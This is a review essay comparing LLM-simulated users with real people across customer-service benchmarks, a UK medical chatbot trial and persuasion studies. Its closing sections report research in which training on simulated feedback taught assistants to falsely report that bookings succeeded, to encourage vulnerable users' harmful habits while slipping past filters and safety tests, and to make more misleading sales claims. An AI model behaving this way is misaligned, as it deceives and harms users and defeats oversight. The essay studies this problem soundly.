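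In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, a different team (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such measures could detect a bad simulator. They deliberately spoiled simulated users, for example by telling them to approve broken work, and checked whether the scores fell. The behavioural part of the User-Sim Index did little better than chance. It ranked a normal group of simulated users higher about 55 percent of the time when the other group approved broken work, and about 61 percent of the time when the other group revealed all its requirements at the start.

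This result comes from a different setting, in which users ask agents to build things like web apps and games. The normal simulated users there were also unrealistic, so making them worse could accidentally make them look more human. For instance, cutting their conversations short brought them closer to the length of real ones. Still, a high score for behaviour is poor evidence that a simulated customer will notice when an agent has failed.

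### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues studied fewer tasks but a wider range of people. They recruited nine groups from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most with about 40 people. Each participant completed four of 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent.

To choose the tasks, they first ran the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. Each task therefore had a simulated success rate of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 percent, and they took three tasks from each level. They then calculated the calibration error as

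ECE = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the success rate with people at level i, sᵢ is the rate with simulated customers, and wᵢ is the share of human conversations at that level.

For participants in the United States, the two largest gaps were at the first and fourth levels. At the first level, which had the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with simulated customers but succeeded 30.8 percent of the time with people. At the fourth, it succeeded 60 percent of the time with simulated customers and 39.0 percent with people, a gap of 21.0 points in the other direction. The two gaps average 25.9 points.

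The calibration error over all six levels was 15.1 points. If each level has the same weight, the six gaps total 90.6 points. The two largest make up 51.8 points of that, so the other four average 9.7.

The calibration error can be much larger than the level gap because its formula ignores the direction of each gap. The agent's average success rate was 50.0 percent with simulated customers and 45.2 percent with people. This level gap is 4.8 points because the underestimate on the hardest tasks cancelled out much of the overestimate elsewhere. The averages imply that nearly all of the error outside the hardest level was overestimation, since the four smaller gaps add up to 38.8 points when direction is ignored and 38.6 points when it is counted.

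The results also varied between groups of people. The participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were all aged 18 to 34, while those in the United States ranged from 18 to over 55.

| Participants | Agent's success rate (%) | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Standard American English | 50.6 | 11.7 |
| United States, African American Vernacular English | 39.4 | 20.3 |
| India | 46.2 | 18.9 |
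| Kenya | 43.5 | 15.6 |
| Nigeria | 43.7 | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50.0 percent was almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English but 10.6 points too high for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference in success between these two groups remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. The differences between countries were not significant.

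The gap between the American groups was widest among people over 55, at 52.1 percent versus 33.4 percent, although the second figure comes from only 22 people. The study also doesn't show how much of the gap is due to dialect. All the participants in the first group were white and all those in the second were Black, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Simulated customers were again too polite, using polite words in 39.2 percent of their turns, compared with 19.9 percent for people. They also asked questions roughly twice as often. But their messages were about as long as people's, averaging 13.4 words compared with roughly 12.5 for the American participants.

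### How far the evidence supports an "easy mode"

An agent's success rate depends on which model plays the customer. Seshadri and colleagues ran GPT-4o as the agent on all 115 retail tasks and measured success rates from 67.0 percent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer to 75.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), a test of agents that can ask users for help, the agent scored 39.2 with GPT-4.1 as the user and 44.5 with GPT-5, although the paper describes its simulated user as stable across models.

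In the most recent check, *CUEing User Simulators*, Kantharuban and Mueller (2026) compared 483 of the human conversations from the study by Zhou and colleagues with new simulations, again using GPT-5.2 as the agent. They also had a language model label who or what caused each failure, and a researcher reviewed batches of the labels. The last column of the table leaves out failures caused by the customer or the test environment.

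| Customer | Success rate (%) | Success rate without those failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61 | 75 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 70 | 81 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 40 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 53 |

By the plain success rate, only GPT-5.4 Mini made the test easier. When failures the agent didn't cause are left out, Gemini did too. Gemini's simulated customers caused only 9 percent of the failures in their conversations, and the figures suggest that most of the rest came from the test environment rather than the agent. So the success rate can be low even when the simulated customers are easy to serve. The adjusted figures are rough, because the adjustment removes a different set of conversations for each simulator. Even taken at face value, they show an advantage of 6 to 9 points for the two stronger models, while Llama 3.1 8B still made the test harder.

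#### Hard tasks and regression to the mean

In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, simulated customers lowered the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks, whereas an easy mode should raise it on all tasks. Regression to the mean may explain part of this. When someone picks out extreme results that are partly due to luck, later results tend to be less extreme.

The same five runs determined both a task's difficulty and its simulated success rate. If the agent's true success rate on a task is 30 percent, it has a 17 percent chance (0.7⁵) of failing all five runs, and the task will then count as having a success rate of zero. If true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, the agent would succeed in an average of 14 percent of new runs on the tasks it had failed all five times, even with the same simulated customer. That would account for almost half of the 30.8-point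 gap.

The effect is much smaller in the middle of the scale. Tasks with three successes out of five would fall only from 60 to 57 percent, which leaves 18 of the 21 points unexplained. The overestimate on moderately difficult tasks is therefore more convincing than the underestimate on the hardest ones.

Under the same assumption, a perfect copy of the simulator would have a calibration error of about 8.6 points compared with the original five runs. The real distribution is unknown, and the effect would be smaller if the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the others. But the labels do seem unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues reran the simulation with an instruction to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level, although average success fell only from 50.0 to 46.7 percent.

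The 11.7-point error for speakers of Standard American English is thus not far above what chance might produce. The 20.3-point error for speakers of African American Vernacular English is harder to attribute to chance. Both groups were compared with the same simulated results, so unstable labels cannot easily explain the difference between the two errors.

Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by basing each task's difficulty on the agent's average success across all their simulators, so chance results in a few runs of one model matter much less.

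#### People playing a part

The human participants were also playing assigned roles. A real customer who has bought the wrong suitcase knows what they want instead, but a participant has to remember it from a page of instructions. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers by hand. With people, they attributed 62.2 percent of the failures to the customer alone and 24.5 percent to the agent alone. With simulated customers, the figures were 40.0 and 48.9 percent.

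Some of these failures are realistic, because real customers also misunderstand questions and leave things out. But a participant who overlooks half a sentence about a fallback option has made a mistake that a real customer might not make. Language models are good at following written instructions, which may give them an advantage in the test unrelated to how easy they are to serve.

Zhou and colleagues removed some of these mistakes by having GPT-5 screen the human conversations and keeping only those in which the participant played the role well enough. This may be why Kantharuban and Mueller attributed only 21 percent of the failures in that dataset's human conversations to the customer, though they also used a different method and a different agent. But in a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected six of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If it tends to reject the more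 erratic participants, those who remain are less erratic than real customers, and the true gap is larger than the measured one.

Role-playing participants could behave differently from real customers. Paid participants may type short answers to finish sooner, which would make customers seem terser than they are. They also have no money at stake and no reason to take their business elsewhere, so they probably show less anger than someone whose refund has gone missing.

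#### What counts as success

The automatic check often disagrees with the people who had the conversations. Participants in the study by Zhou and colleagues rated 70.6 percent of the conversations that failed the check as successful, and 33 percent of those that passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were about as likely to consider a conversation successful when the agent failed the check as when it passed.

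Neither the customer's judgment nor the check is always right. An agent that refuses a request the policy forbids should pass, even though the customer leaves without a refund. Among conversations that participants said had failed because of policy, 81 percent passed the check. Customers can also be satisfied with a wrong result because they do not see the database. Kantharuban and Mueller describe an agent that offered a customer blue earbuds as the cheapest option and prepared the exchange after the customer agreed, although the task required a different pair.

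The check also has known faults. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent that returns only empty replies passes 38 percent of the airline tasks, because some tasks are deliberately impossible and doing nothing leaves the database in its correct state. This agent did better than one based on GPT-4o.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the same tasks and the same check applied to people and simulators. That makes the comparison fairer, but the faults may not affect both equally. A person may accept a reasonable alternative that the check does not recognise, while a language model that follows its instructions closely is more likely to end up with the expected database. Part of the 14.2-point gap could therefore reflect how literally the customers followed their instructions.

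#### Choosing between agents

The studies provide good evidence that many simulated customers are too polite, and moderate evidence that capable ones make an agent seem to perform better than it does with people. The size of this overestimate is uncertain and varies with the model, the difficulty of the task and the group of people used for comparison.

The effect gap is the important number for a company choosing between two agents. The comparison still holds if simulated customers raise both agents' scores equally, but if they add ten points to an agent that handles vague requests badly and nothing to one that handles them well, the company may choose the wrong one. Neither team can tell whether this happens, because each tested only one agent with people. Zhou and colleagues also ran five simulators with a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, but had no new human conversations to compare with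 the results. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to check whether the ranking holds.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared rankings of several agents, using 351 sessions in which people worked with agents on things like apps and documents. Of the six simulators they tested, the one that behaved most like real users did not produce the rankings closest to theirs.

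## Medical advice: simulated patients and 1,298 members of the public

Many tests of medical chatbots use simulated patients, which are language models that describe symptoms and ask for advice. (In medical schools, the term usually means human actors.) The customer-service studies compared an agent's success with real and simulated customers. A British trial made a similar comparison for medical chatbots and also tested them without a patient, so it shows how much accuracy they lose in conversation and how much of that loss simulated patients reproduce.

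### The trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom through Prolific between August and October 2024 for *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026). Participants imagined they had fallen ill at home, and most worked through two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. The scenarios also contained irrelevant details, such as the student's degree subject, so participants had to work out what mattered.

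Participants then had to choose which health service they needed, from five options ranging from self-care to an ambulance, and name every medical condition relevant to that choice. Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right action. Four others, who did not know the intended answers, had listed the plausible conditions. A participant's answer about conditions counted as correct if it named at least one on the combined list.

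Bean and colleagues randomly assigned each participant GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or no chatbot. Those without a chatbot, the control group, used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the three chatbots, and ran 300 conversations in which GPT-4o took the participant's place and consulted a chatbot.

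| | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots given the full scenario | 94.9 | 56.3 |
| Simulated patients with a chatbot | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Real people with a chatbot | under 34.5 | under 44.2 |

People using a chatbot chose the right action about as often as the control group but were worse at naming a condition. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher, which implies that its success rate was at most about 48 percent.

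Simulated patients scored higher than real patients, by at least 26 points for conditions and at least 13 points for actions. For conditions, the simulated patients still scored 34 points below the chatbots alone, a little over half of the real patients' drop of at least 60 points. For actions, the simulated patients showed no drop from the chatbots' own score.

The result for actions is hard to interpret because GPT-4o, acting as the simulated patient, made the final choice. It chose the right action 64.7 percent of the time when it read the scenarios directly. In the simulation it had instructions to act as a patient without medical knowledge, but models do not reliably follow such instructions. Some of the simulated patients' correct choices may therefore have come from GPT-4o's own knowledge instead of the chatbot's advice.

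### Where the conversations broke down

Accuracy fell at two stages in the real conversations. First, the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in an average of 69 percent of conversations (65.7 percent with GPT-4o, 67.0 percent with Llama 3 and 73.2 percent with Command R+), which was 26 percentage points below their score with the full scenario. Accuracy then fell by at least another 34 points because many participants left the correct suggestion out of their final answer.

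To study the first loss, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of chatbot and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. One participant in the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Simulated customers, by contrast, tend to give their details early.

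Omitting one symptom detail could change the advice a user receives. In an example from Bean and colleagues, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, in a scenario about bleeding around the brain. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A simulated patient that faithfully repeats its instructions would probably mention the sudden onset every time, so a test with such patients could miss this failure.

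The chatbots also made mistakes. In two of the 30 conversations, they started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant gave more detail. In two others, they focused on a minor term in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One chatbot recommended that a participant in Britain call both an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number.

Doctors do not expect patients to know which symptoms matter, so they ask about them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first account and a usable medical question the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the referral letter and the doctor's questions were enough to reach the final diagnosis in 66 cases. If a simulated patient volunteers everything, a chatbot can pass the evaluation without showing that it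 can ask for missing information.

As for the second loss, the chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0 percent were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7 percent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. Two participants seem to have trusted the chatbot because it sounded human, and one of them said it "seemed pretty confident".

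Part of the second loss may come from the scoring. It did not penalize wrong conditions, so a longer list was more likely to contain a correct one. Participants gave short lists even though the question asked for all relevant conditions. But the control group answered the same question under the same scoring and did better, so scoring alone does not explain why the chatbots failed to help.

### Why the simulated patients failed as a test

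Salisbury (2026), in *AI medical chatbots*, compares the trial's result to a drug that works in a test tube but not in people. Simulated patients could still be a useful intermediate test if they failed in the same scenarios as people. A developer could then fix the chatbot's failures in those scenarios first, even if the simulated patients' average score was too high.

To check this, Bean and colleagues plotted real people's accuracy in each scenario against simulated patients' accuracy and fitted a straight line. The slope is how many points real accuracy rises, on average, for each extra point of simulated accuracy. If simulated patients did 50 points better on pneumonia than on gallstones, a slope of 1 would mean we should expect real people to do 50 points better on pneumonia too. The simulated scores would not help predict which condition people find harder if the slope were 0.

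| Chatbot | Slope for conditions | Slope for actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.33 ± 0.25 |
| Llama 3 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | 0.31 ± 0.31 |
| Command R+ | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |

The simulated patients' scores in identifying conditions did not indicate which scenarios real people would fail. Subtracting 26 points from every simulated score would correct the average but would not make the results for individual scenarios any more predictable. Each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, so the margins around its slope are wide and a moderate relationship remains possible, especially for Command R+. However, all six margins exclude a slope of 1.

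The slopes for actions somewhat understate how closely simulated accuracy followed people's accuracy. If people's accuracy ranged from 30 to 60 percent across the scenarios and simulated accuracy from 0 to 100, the slope would be only 0.3 even if the scenarios ranked in the same order on both. Simulated accuracy for actions was either 0 or 100 percent in 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, meaning that the simulated patients chose the right action in none of the ten conversations or in all of them.

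Such results don't show how many people will make the wrong choice, which is the risk a health service most needs to know about. If all ten simulated patients choose correctly, the spread ratio is 0, and a developer would conclude that the scenario was safe even if 60 percent of real people got it wrong.

Ten simulated conversations that all end in the same choice provide hardly more information about that choice than one would, so the 300 conversations are closer to 30 independent results. This uniformity is partly due to the design, because the same model played every patient from the same basic prompt, whereas the human participants were chosen to resemble the adult population.

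Exam questions were no better than simulated patients as a substitute for real users. Bean and colleagues tested the chatbots on 236 medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80 percent on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20 percent of its users answered correctly in the matching scenario.

### Limits of the trial

The participants were not ill. Like the people who played customers, they worked from a written text, which may have made their messages less complete than real patients' messages. But real patients have no written summary to consult, and fear or pain may make them harder to understand. It is unclear which effect is larger. The simulated patients worked from the same scenarios, so comparing them with the participants is fair in this respect, but neither group shows how people behave in an emergency.

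Real patients may write even less. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) analysed 1,192 messages that patients sent to a chatbot over 956 medical visits, about 1.25 per visit. These patients were probably also seeing a doctor, so they may have needed the chatbot less than someone deciding alone at home.

Bean and colleagues used a basic prompt for the simulated patients, telling the model to use everyday language and fairly short messages and not to invent symptoms. They did not tell it to forget things, play down symptoms or ignore advice. They adapted the prompt from an earlier study whose method they considered the state of the art, so it is a reasonable test of common practice but not of the best possible simulation.

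The researchers also added the simulations after preregistration (publishing a study's plans before collecting data), so they were free to choose the prompt and the analysis later. Nothing suggests that they chose a prompt that would fail, but this freedom makes the evidence from the simulations weaker than the evidence from the human trial.

The last limit is that the chatbots all date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical tests but say it is unclear whether people using them would also do better. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with newer chatbots yet.

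There is some evidence that newer models handle difficult messages better. *Beyond Idealized Patients* (Li, Jie and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 692 dialogues from real and role-played consultations in which patients contradicted themselves, stated falsehoods, diagnosed themselves or resisted care. Each dialogue stopped after the difficult statement, and the model wrote the doctor's reply. GPT-5 failed in two cases, GPT-4 in 22 and the small model Llama-3.1-8B in 68. This suggests that newer chatbots would reduce the first loss in the trial, but it does not show that people would be more likely to take up a correct suggestion.

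### More difficult simulated patients

Simulated patients remain common in medical research. In June 2026, an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre (2026) said that relying on them was one of the main limitations of new papers on diagnostic AI. Several teams have responded to such concerns by making their simulated patients less cooperative.

In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) tested five recent models as doctors on 85 cases, with Claude Opus 4.5 playing the patient. The table shows the models' average diagnostic accuracy with a cooperative patient and with three kinds of difficult patient.

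| Simulated patient | Correct diagnoses (%) |
|---|---|
| Cooperative | 78.8 |
| Incoherent | 81.2 |
| Withholds information | 68.9 |
| Invents symptoms | 56.5 |

The incoherent simulated patients did not lower the models' accuracy, because they talked more and so revealed slightly more of the relevant facts. A confused real person may leave facts out. Simulated patients who withheld information lowered accuracy by only 10 points, and models that asked many questions recovered some of what was missing. With cooperative patients, the models took between 9 and 18 turns on average, and many real users might give up before then.

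It can be hard to get a model to play a difficult patient. Luo and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because it followed all nine behaviour scripts in a pilot test, while the three alternatives followed between two and six. A developer who asks a model to be difficult may therefore get a more cooperative patient than intended.

Difficult simulated patients can expose failures that cooperative ones would not. *SIM-UT* (2026), a test of chatbots that judge how urgently someone needs care, uses simulated patients who reveal their symptoms gradually and play down the risk. In one conversation, the chatbot correctly advised emergency care but withdrew its advice after the patient made light of the symptom without adding any new facts. When *VeriSim* (2026) made simulated patients communicate less clearly, the medical model Meditron-70B's score fell from 78.4 to 62.8.

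Other teams have tried to make simulated patients more realistic. *The complexities of patient-centred conversational artificial intelligence* (Matos, Buege and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,053 real conversations between patients and a chatbot, then built a simulator that controls medical facts, emotion, strategy and style separately. Fifteen people who tried to tell its conversations from real ones were right 55 percent of the time, close to chance. Changing the patient's communication style significantly altered the urgency four models assigned to a case. In *Think Like a Doctor* (2026), three doctors compared a new simulator with an older one in 41 dialogues. They preferred the new one in 46.3 percent and the old one in 24.4 percent, and said vague answers made the patient feel authentic.

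Realistic conversation is a sensible goal, but it is different from predicting where people will fail. The patients in the British trial failed most often after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. A test like *MedDialBench* cannot detect that failure, however difficult its patients are, because it scores the chatbot's diagnosis and not what the patient concludes from the advice.

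## Persuasion and manipulation: customers who leave and users who are vulnerable

In the customer-service and medical studies, the researchers told both the people and the language models what to want. A participant told to exchange a keyboard can't lose interest in the way that someone deciding whether to spend money can. An AI agent that sells or persuades has to deal with people who are about to leave. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulated customers with people who were deciding whether to spend their own money.

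The study measures what Chen calls decision fidelity, meaning whether simulated people move towards or away from a decision as real people do. This is separate from whether they sound real. For example, a simulated customer could write short, blunt messages and still end up asking about the price every time.

### Sales conversations with real payments

The data are 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service. The customers were parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment. Chen cut those off at the payment, because later messages about using the service would have revealed the outcome.

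Chen then cut each conversation in a sample at three points, after about 30, 60 and 90 percent of the customer's messages. At each point, a language model was given the conversation so far and a short profile of the parent, and wrote the customer's next message. That message could be compared with the real customer's, since both followed the same conversation. If the simulated customer had talked to the agent from the start, an early difference could have changed what the agent said afterwards.

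A language model also assigned each of the two messages to one of five stages, scored from 0 to 4: resisting, exploring, engaging, considering and deciding. The level gap is therefore measured in stages. In the main test, on 374 conversations, simulated versions of eventual buyers were too interested by 0.09 stages on average, compared with 0.40 for simulated versions of people who never bought.

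| | Real messages (%) | Simulated messages (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-buyers: resisting | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| Non-buyers: considering | 21.9 | 40.1 |
| Non-buyers: deciding | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Buyers: resisting | 16.0 | 13.6 |
| Buyers: considering | 33.7 | 46.6 |

The simulated non-buyers were no more likely than real ones to be about to pay. But many were considering the offer where the real person was backing away. For example, one simulated parent asked "How much?" where the real parent had written "Busy".

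The result does not depend on one model. Chen used Anthropic's Claude for the main test. When a DeepSeek model played the customer, the gaps were nearly the same (0.10 for buyers and 0.43 for non-buyers). When DeepSeek was the scorer instead, on 150 conversations, the gaps were 0.20 and 0.56.

### What the simulator could not know

Chen concludes that simulators fail specifically on customers who don't buy. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because even a perfect simulator would show a difference between buyers and non-buyers. Real customers know their own budgets and doubts, while the simulator has only the profile and the conversation so far, and neither reveals who will buy.

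Suppose 100 customers have had identical conversations. Fifty then reply that they are busy (stage 0) and 50 ask the price (stage 3). A perfect simulator gives each reply half the time, for an average stage of 1.5. If 10 of the busy customers and 20 of those who asked the price eventually buy, the 70 non-buyers average 1.29 and the 30 buyers average 2. Compared with each group separately, the simulator seems 0.21 stages too interested for non-buyers and 0.50 stages too reluctant for buyers, even though its mix of replies is correct.

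The gaps at each point in the conversation fit this explanation.

| Point in the conversation | Gap for non-buyers | Gap for buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | +0.25 | +0.20 |
| 60 percent | +0.43 | +0.28 |
| 90 percent | +0.50 | −0.20 |

Near the end of the sale, many buyers are about to pay, and the simulator cannot identify them. The small average gap for buyers therefore comes from errors that cancel out, so "reproduced well" is true of the average but not of each stage. Chen attributes the growing difference to language models being unable to represent fading interest, because their training rewards them for being engaged and helpful. That may also be true, but these figures can't separate the two explanations.

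The simulated customers' excess interest overall is harder to dismiss, because a perfect simulator's errors would average zero over all customers. Weighting buyers and non-buyers by their real shares of 28 and 72 percent still leaves the simulated customers 0.31 stages too interested. They resist in 13.5 percent of messages, compared with 22.5 percent for real customers.

Chen also tried a prompt that told the simulated parents they could be uninterested or impatient, or not answer at all. The gap for non-buyers fell to 0.10 stages, but buyers now seemed too reluctant, with a gap of −0.19. Chen sees this as moving the error from one group to the other. By the same reasoning as before, however, the prompt may have worked better than Chen believes, at least on average. With the real shares of buyers and non-buyers, the average gap is only 0.02 stages, about what a good simulator that cannot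 foresee the outcome should achieve. A fairer standard would be how well people predict the next message from the same transcript.

### Why pressure looks effective

For 595 of the replies, Chen had a model label what the sales agent had just done. The table shows how often the customer then seemed to be considering the offer.

| Agent's last move | Real customers (%) | Simulated customers (%) |
|---|---|---|
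| Neutral question | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| Reassurance | 13.4 | 14.9 |
| Answer to an objection | 26.6 | 43.6 |
| Push to close the sale | 41.4 | 52.1 |
| Sales pitch | 45.3 | 75.2 |

The objection about unknown outcomes does not apply to this comparison, because it does not sort customers by what they did later. Real customers were 41.8 points more likely to be considering the offer after a pitch than after a neutral question. The difference for simulated customers was 70.5 points, so the effect gap is +28.7. The agent chose when to pitch, so 41.8 points is not the true effect of pitching. But the comparison between real and simulated customers is fair, because both received the same pitches at the same moments.

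A company that trained a sales agent on such customers would reward it too much for pitching. The agent would also get too little practice with reluctant customers, because 10.7 percent of simulated customers resisted after a push to close, compared with 18.9 percent of real ones.

The study has one author and uses data from one company, which has not released the conversations. No person has checked the model's labels. Real customers write tersely, and a scoring model may wrongly label curt messages as resistance, which would exaggerate the gap. Changing the scoring model only partly guards against this, because both models may make the same error. Chen also notes that parents negotiating for their children in China may refuse in indirect ways that are less common elsewhere.

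The study compares simulated and real customers only at points where the real customer replied, so despite its title, it does not measure customers who stop answering. A simulated customer who always replies would differ even more from people who go silent, so the true gap may be larger.

### Persuading people and persuading models

In studies of opinions, some simulated people yield too easily and others too rarely. This suggests that a general readiness to be persuaded may not fully explain why simulated customers show too much interest after a sales pitch.

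On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and mark any reply that changes their mind. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) collected 3,016 pairs of replies. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other, to the same post, had not. Eight language models played the poster and judged each reply separately. They were right 54 to 59 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

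GLM-4.7 accepted about 33 percent of the replies and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite about 80 percent, compared with 50 percent for the real posters. The wording of the prompt mattered just as much. When Gemini had to predict as an outside observer whether the poster would be persuaded, its acceptance rate fell to about 20 percent. All eight models had lower acceptance rates in this role, so a researcher can make the same model appear easier or harder to persuade by changing the role it is given.

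Some of the disagreement with people is unavoidable. The models had no information about the posters beyond their posts, and a poster may have ignored a good reply because another had already settled the matter. In the study, replies based on emotion alone persuaded 42 percent of people but only 24 percent of the simulated posters. That difference would count as idealization if the norm is that people should respond to reasons rather than feelings, but the evidence is weak because only about 60 replies were of this kind.

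In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued about claims such as "Social media are making people stupid" with people who rated their agreement after each of its messages. The researchers grouped 84 people by the pattern of their ratings. For 44 of them, the ratings hardly changed. The other 40 people's ratings moved by an average of 44 points on a 100-point scale, mostly early in the conversation, and then drifted partly back.

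The researchers then replaced the people with language models and compared GPT-5 with a simple program that only repeated that the claim was true, or that it was false. The simulated people moved 7.6 points more in response to the program than to GPT-5's arguments. In one debate about internet censorship, GPT-5 left a simulated person's belief at 3 points out of 100, while the program moved it to 92.

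A company using these simulated people to choose a persuasive model would rank the repeating program second of six persuaders, ahead of four recent language models. Moore and colleagues did not test the program on people, so its exact effect on them is unknown, but a jump of 89 points seems very unlikely.

They also built a simulated person whose beliefs a separate probabilistic model updates after each message. With this version, the repeating program came last. A language model rated this version's conversations 81 out of 100 for human-likeness, compared with 80 for real people's and 65 for those of ordinary simulated people. But when the researchers used it to predict particular people's final beliefs on a single topic, its average error was 14.3 points, barely below the ordinary version's 14.5.

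Simulated people can also arrive at a plausible opinion for the wrong reasons. In the British experiment by Pohl and colleagues, participants ranked the comments they had read by how convincing they were. The models' rankings were almost unrelated to those of the people they were simulating. Each model also tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant it was playing, while the real participants disagreed with one another.

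The wording of the question affected simulated participants in a way it did not affect people. Some participants saw the statement that everyone should receive a basic income, and others saw its opposite. After reading the comments, people's support fell by 0.43 points with the first wording and 0.36 with the second, on a five-point scale. Among participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, support fell by 0.54 and 0.05. A researcher using the simulation to test which wording makes people more open to an argument would have found a difference that came from the simulation.

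### Training a model to win approval

Such errors matter more when developers train a model on simulated reactions, because training strengthens whatever the simulated people reward. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), 20 simulated customers with different personas chose between two sales pitches for the same product. The researchers then trained the model that wrote the pitches to produce more like the winning ones. They repeated this with simulated voters and social media users.

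Training usually made the messages more successful and less honest, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The share of pitches with false or misleading product claims rose from 2.3 to 2.6 percent for one version of Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.9 to 1.4 percent for one version of Qwen3 8B. On social media, the share of posts with false information rose from 1.7 to 4.8 percent for Qwen but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent for Llama.

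El and Zou also tested the trained Llama's pitches on people, who preferred them to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. The simulated customers had preferred them 55.9 percent of the time, so the simulation predicted people's average preference almost exactly. This is compatible with the sales study, because someone choosing between two pitches can't walk away. Nearly all the trained model's pitches contained no false claims, so the result doesn't show that people prefer deception.

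An older experiment gave simulated users a more direct role in training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when a company trains an assistant on its users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training.

Each round of training began with thousands of possible opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The assistant replied to a user played by a language model, which rated the reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the assistant to make replies like the first group more likely and replies like the second less likely, then repeated the process with the updated assistant.

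| Setting | The user's situation | What the assistant learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Booking | Wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | To lie that the booking succeeded, or discourage the user from booking |
| Advice | Is unsure whether to try something harmful | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Asks a question that reveals an opinion | To agree, even with extreme views |

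These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. They also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so they were not limited to one small model.

#### Targeting 2 percent of users

At first, every simulated user gave high ratings to harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for the therapy-style chats, so they mixed vulnerable users with others who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

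Training favours encouraging only the users who seem vulnerable. Suppose encouragement gains one rating point with a vulnerable user and loses one with anyone else. If 2 percent of users are vulnerable, encouraging everybody loses 0.96 points per user on average, while encouraging only those who are more likely than not to be vulnerable gains points on average. For its estimate that a user is vulnerable to rise from 2 percent to above 50 percent, the assistant needs a clue that is more than 49 times as common among vulnerable users as among others.

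The simulated users' profiles contained such clues, since they described vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. In another version, with equal numbers of vulnerable and other users, the profiles differed only in that vulnerable users liked red and the others liked blue. The assistant learned to target the vulnerable users even faster.

When both kinds of users started with identical messages and no profile, the assistant could distinguish them only by their later replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with vulnerable users and 20 percent of conversations with other users.

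#### Attempted remedies

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm, even when the examples made up as much as 75 percent of the data. They then had GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before each round. This often helped, but the assistant could still learn from borderline cases that passed the filter. In the booking setting, it stopped lying about successful bookings and instead learned to talk users out of booking, which the filter often missed.

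Standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) mostly failed to detect the problem. When 2 percent of the users in training were vulnerable, the assistant scored the same as it had before training. Adding safety examples could improve the scores without making the assistant safer in therapy-style chats.

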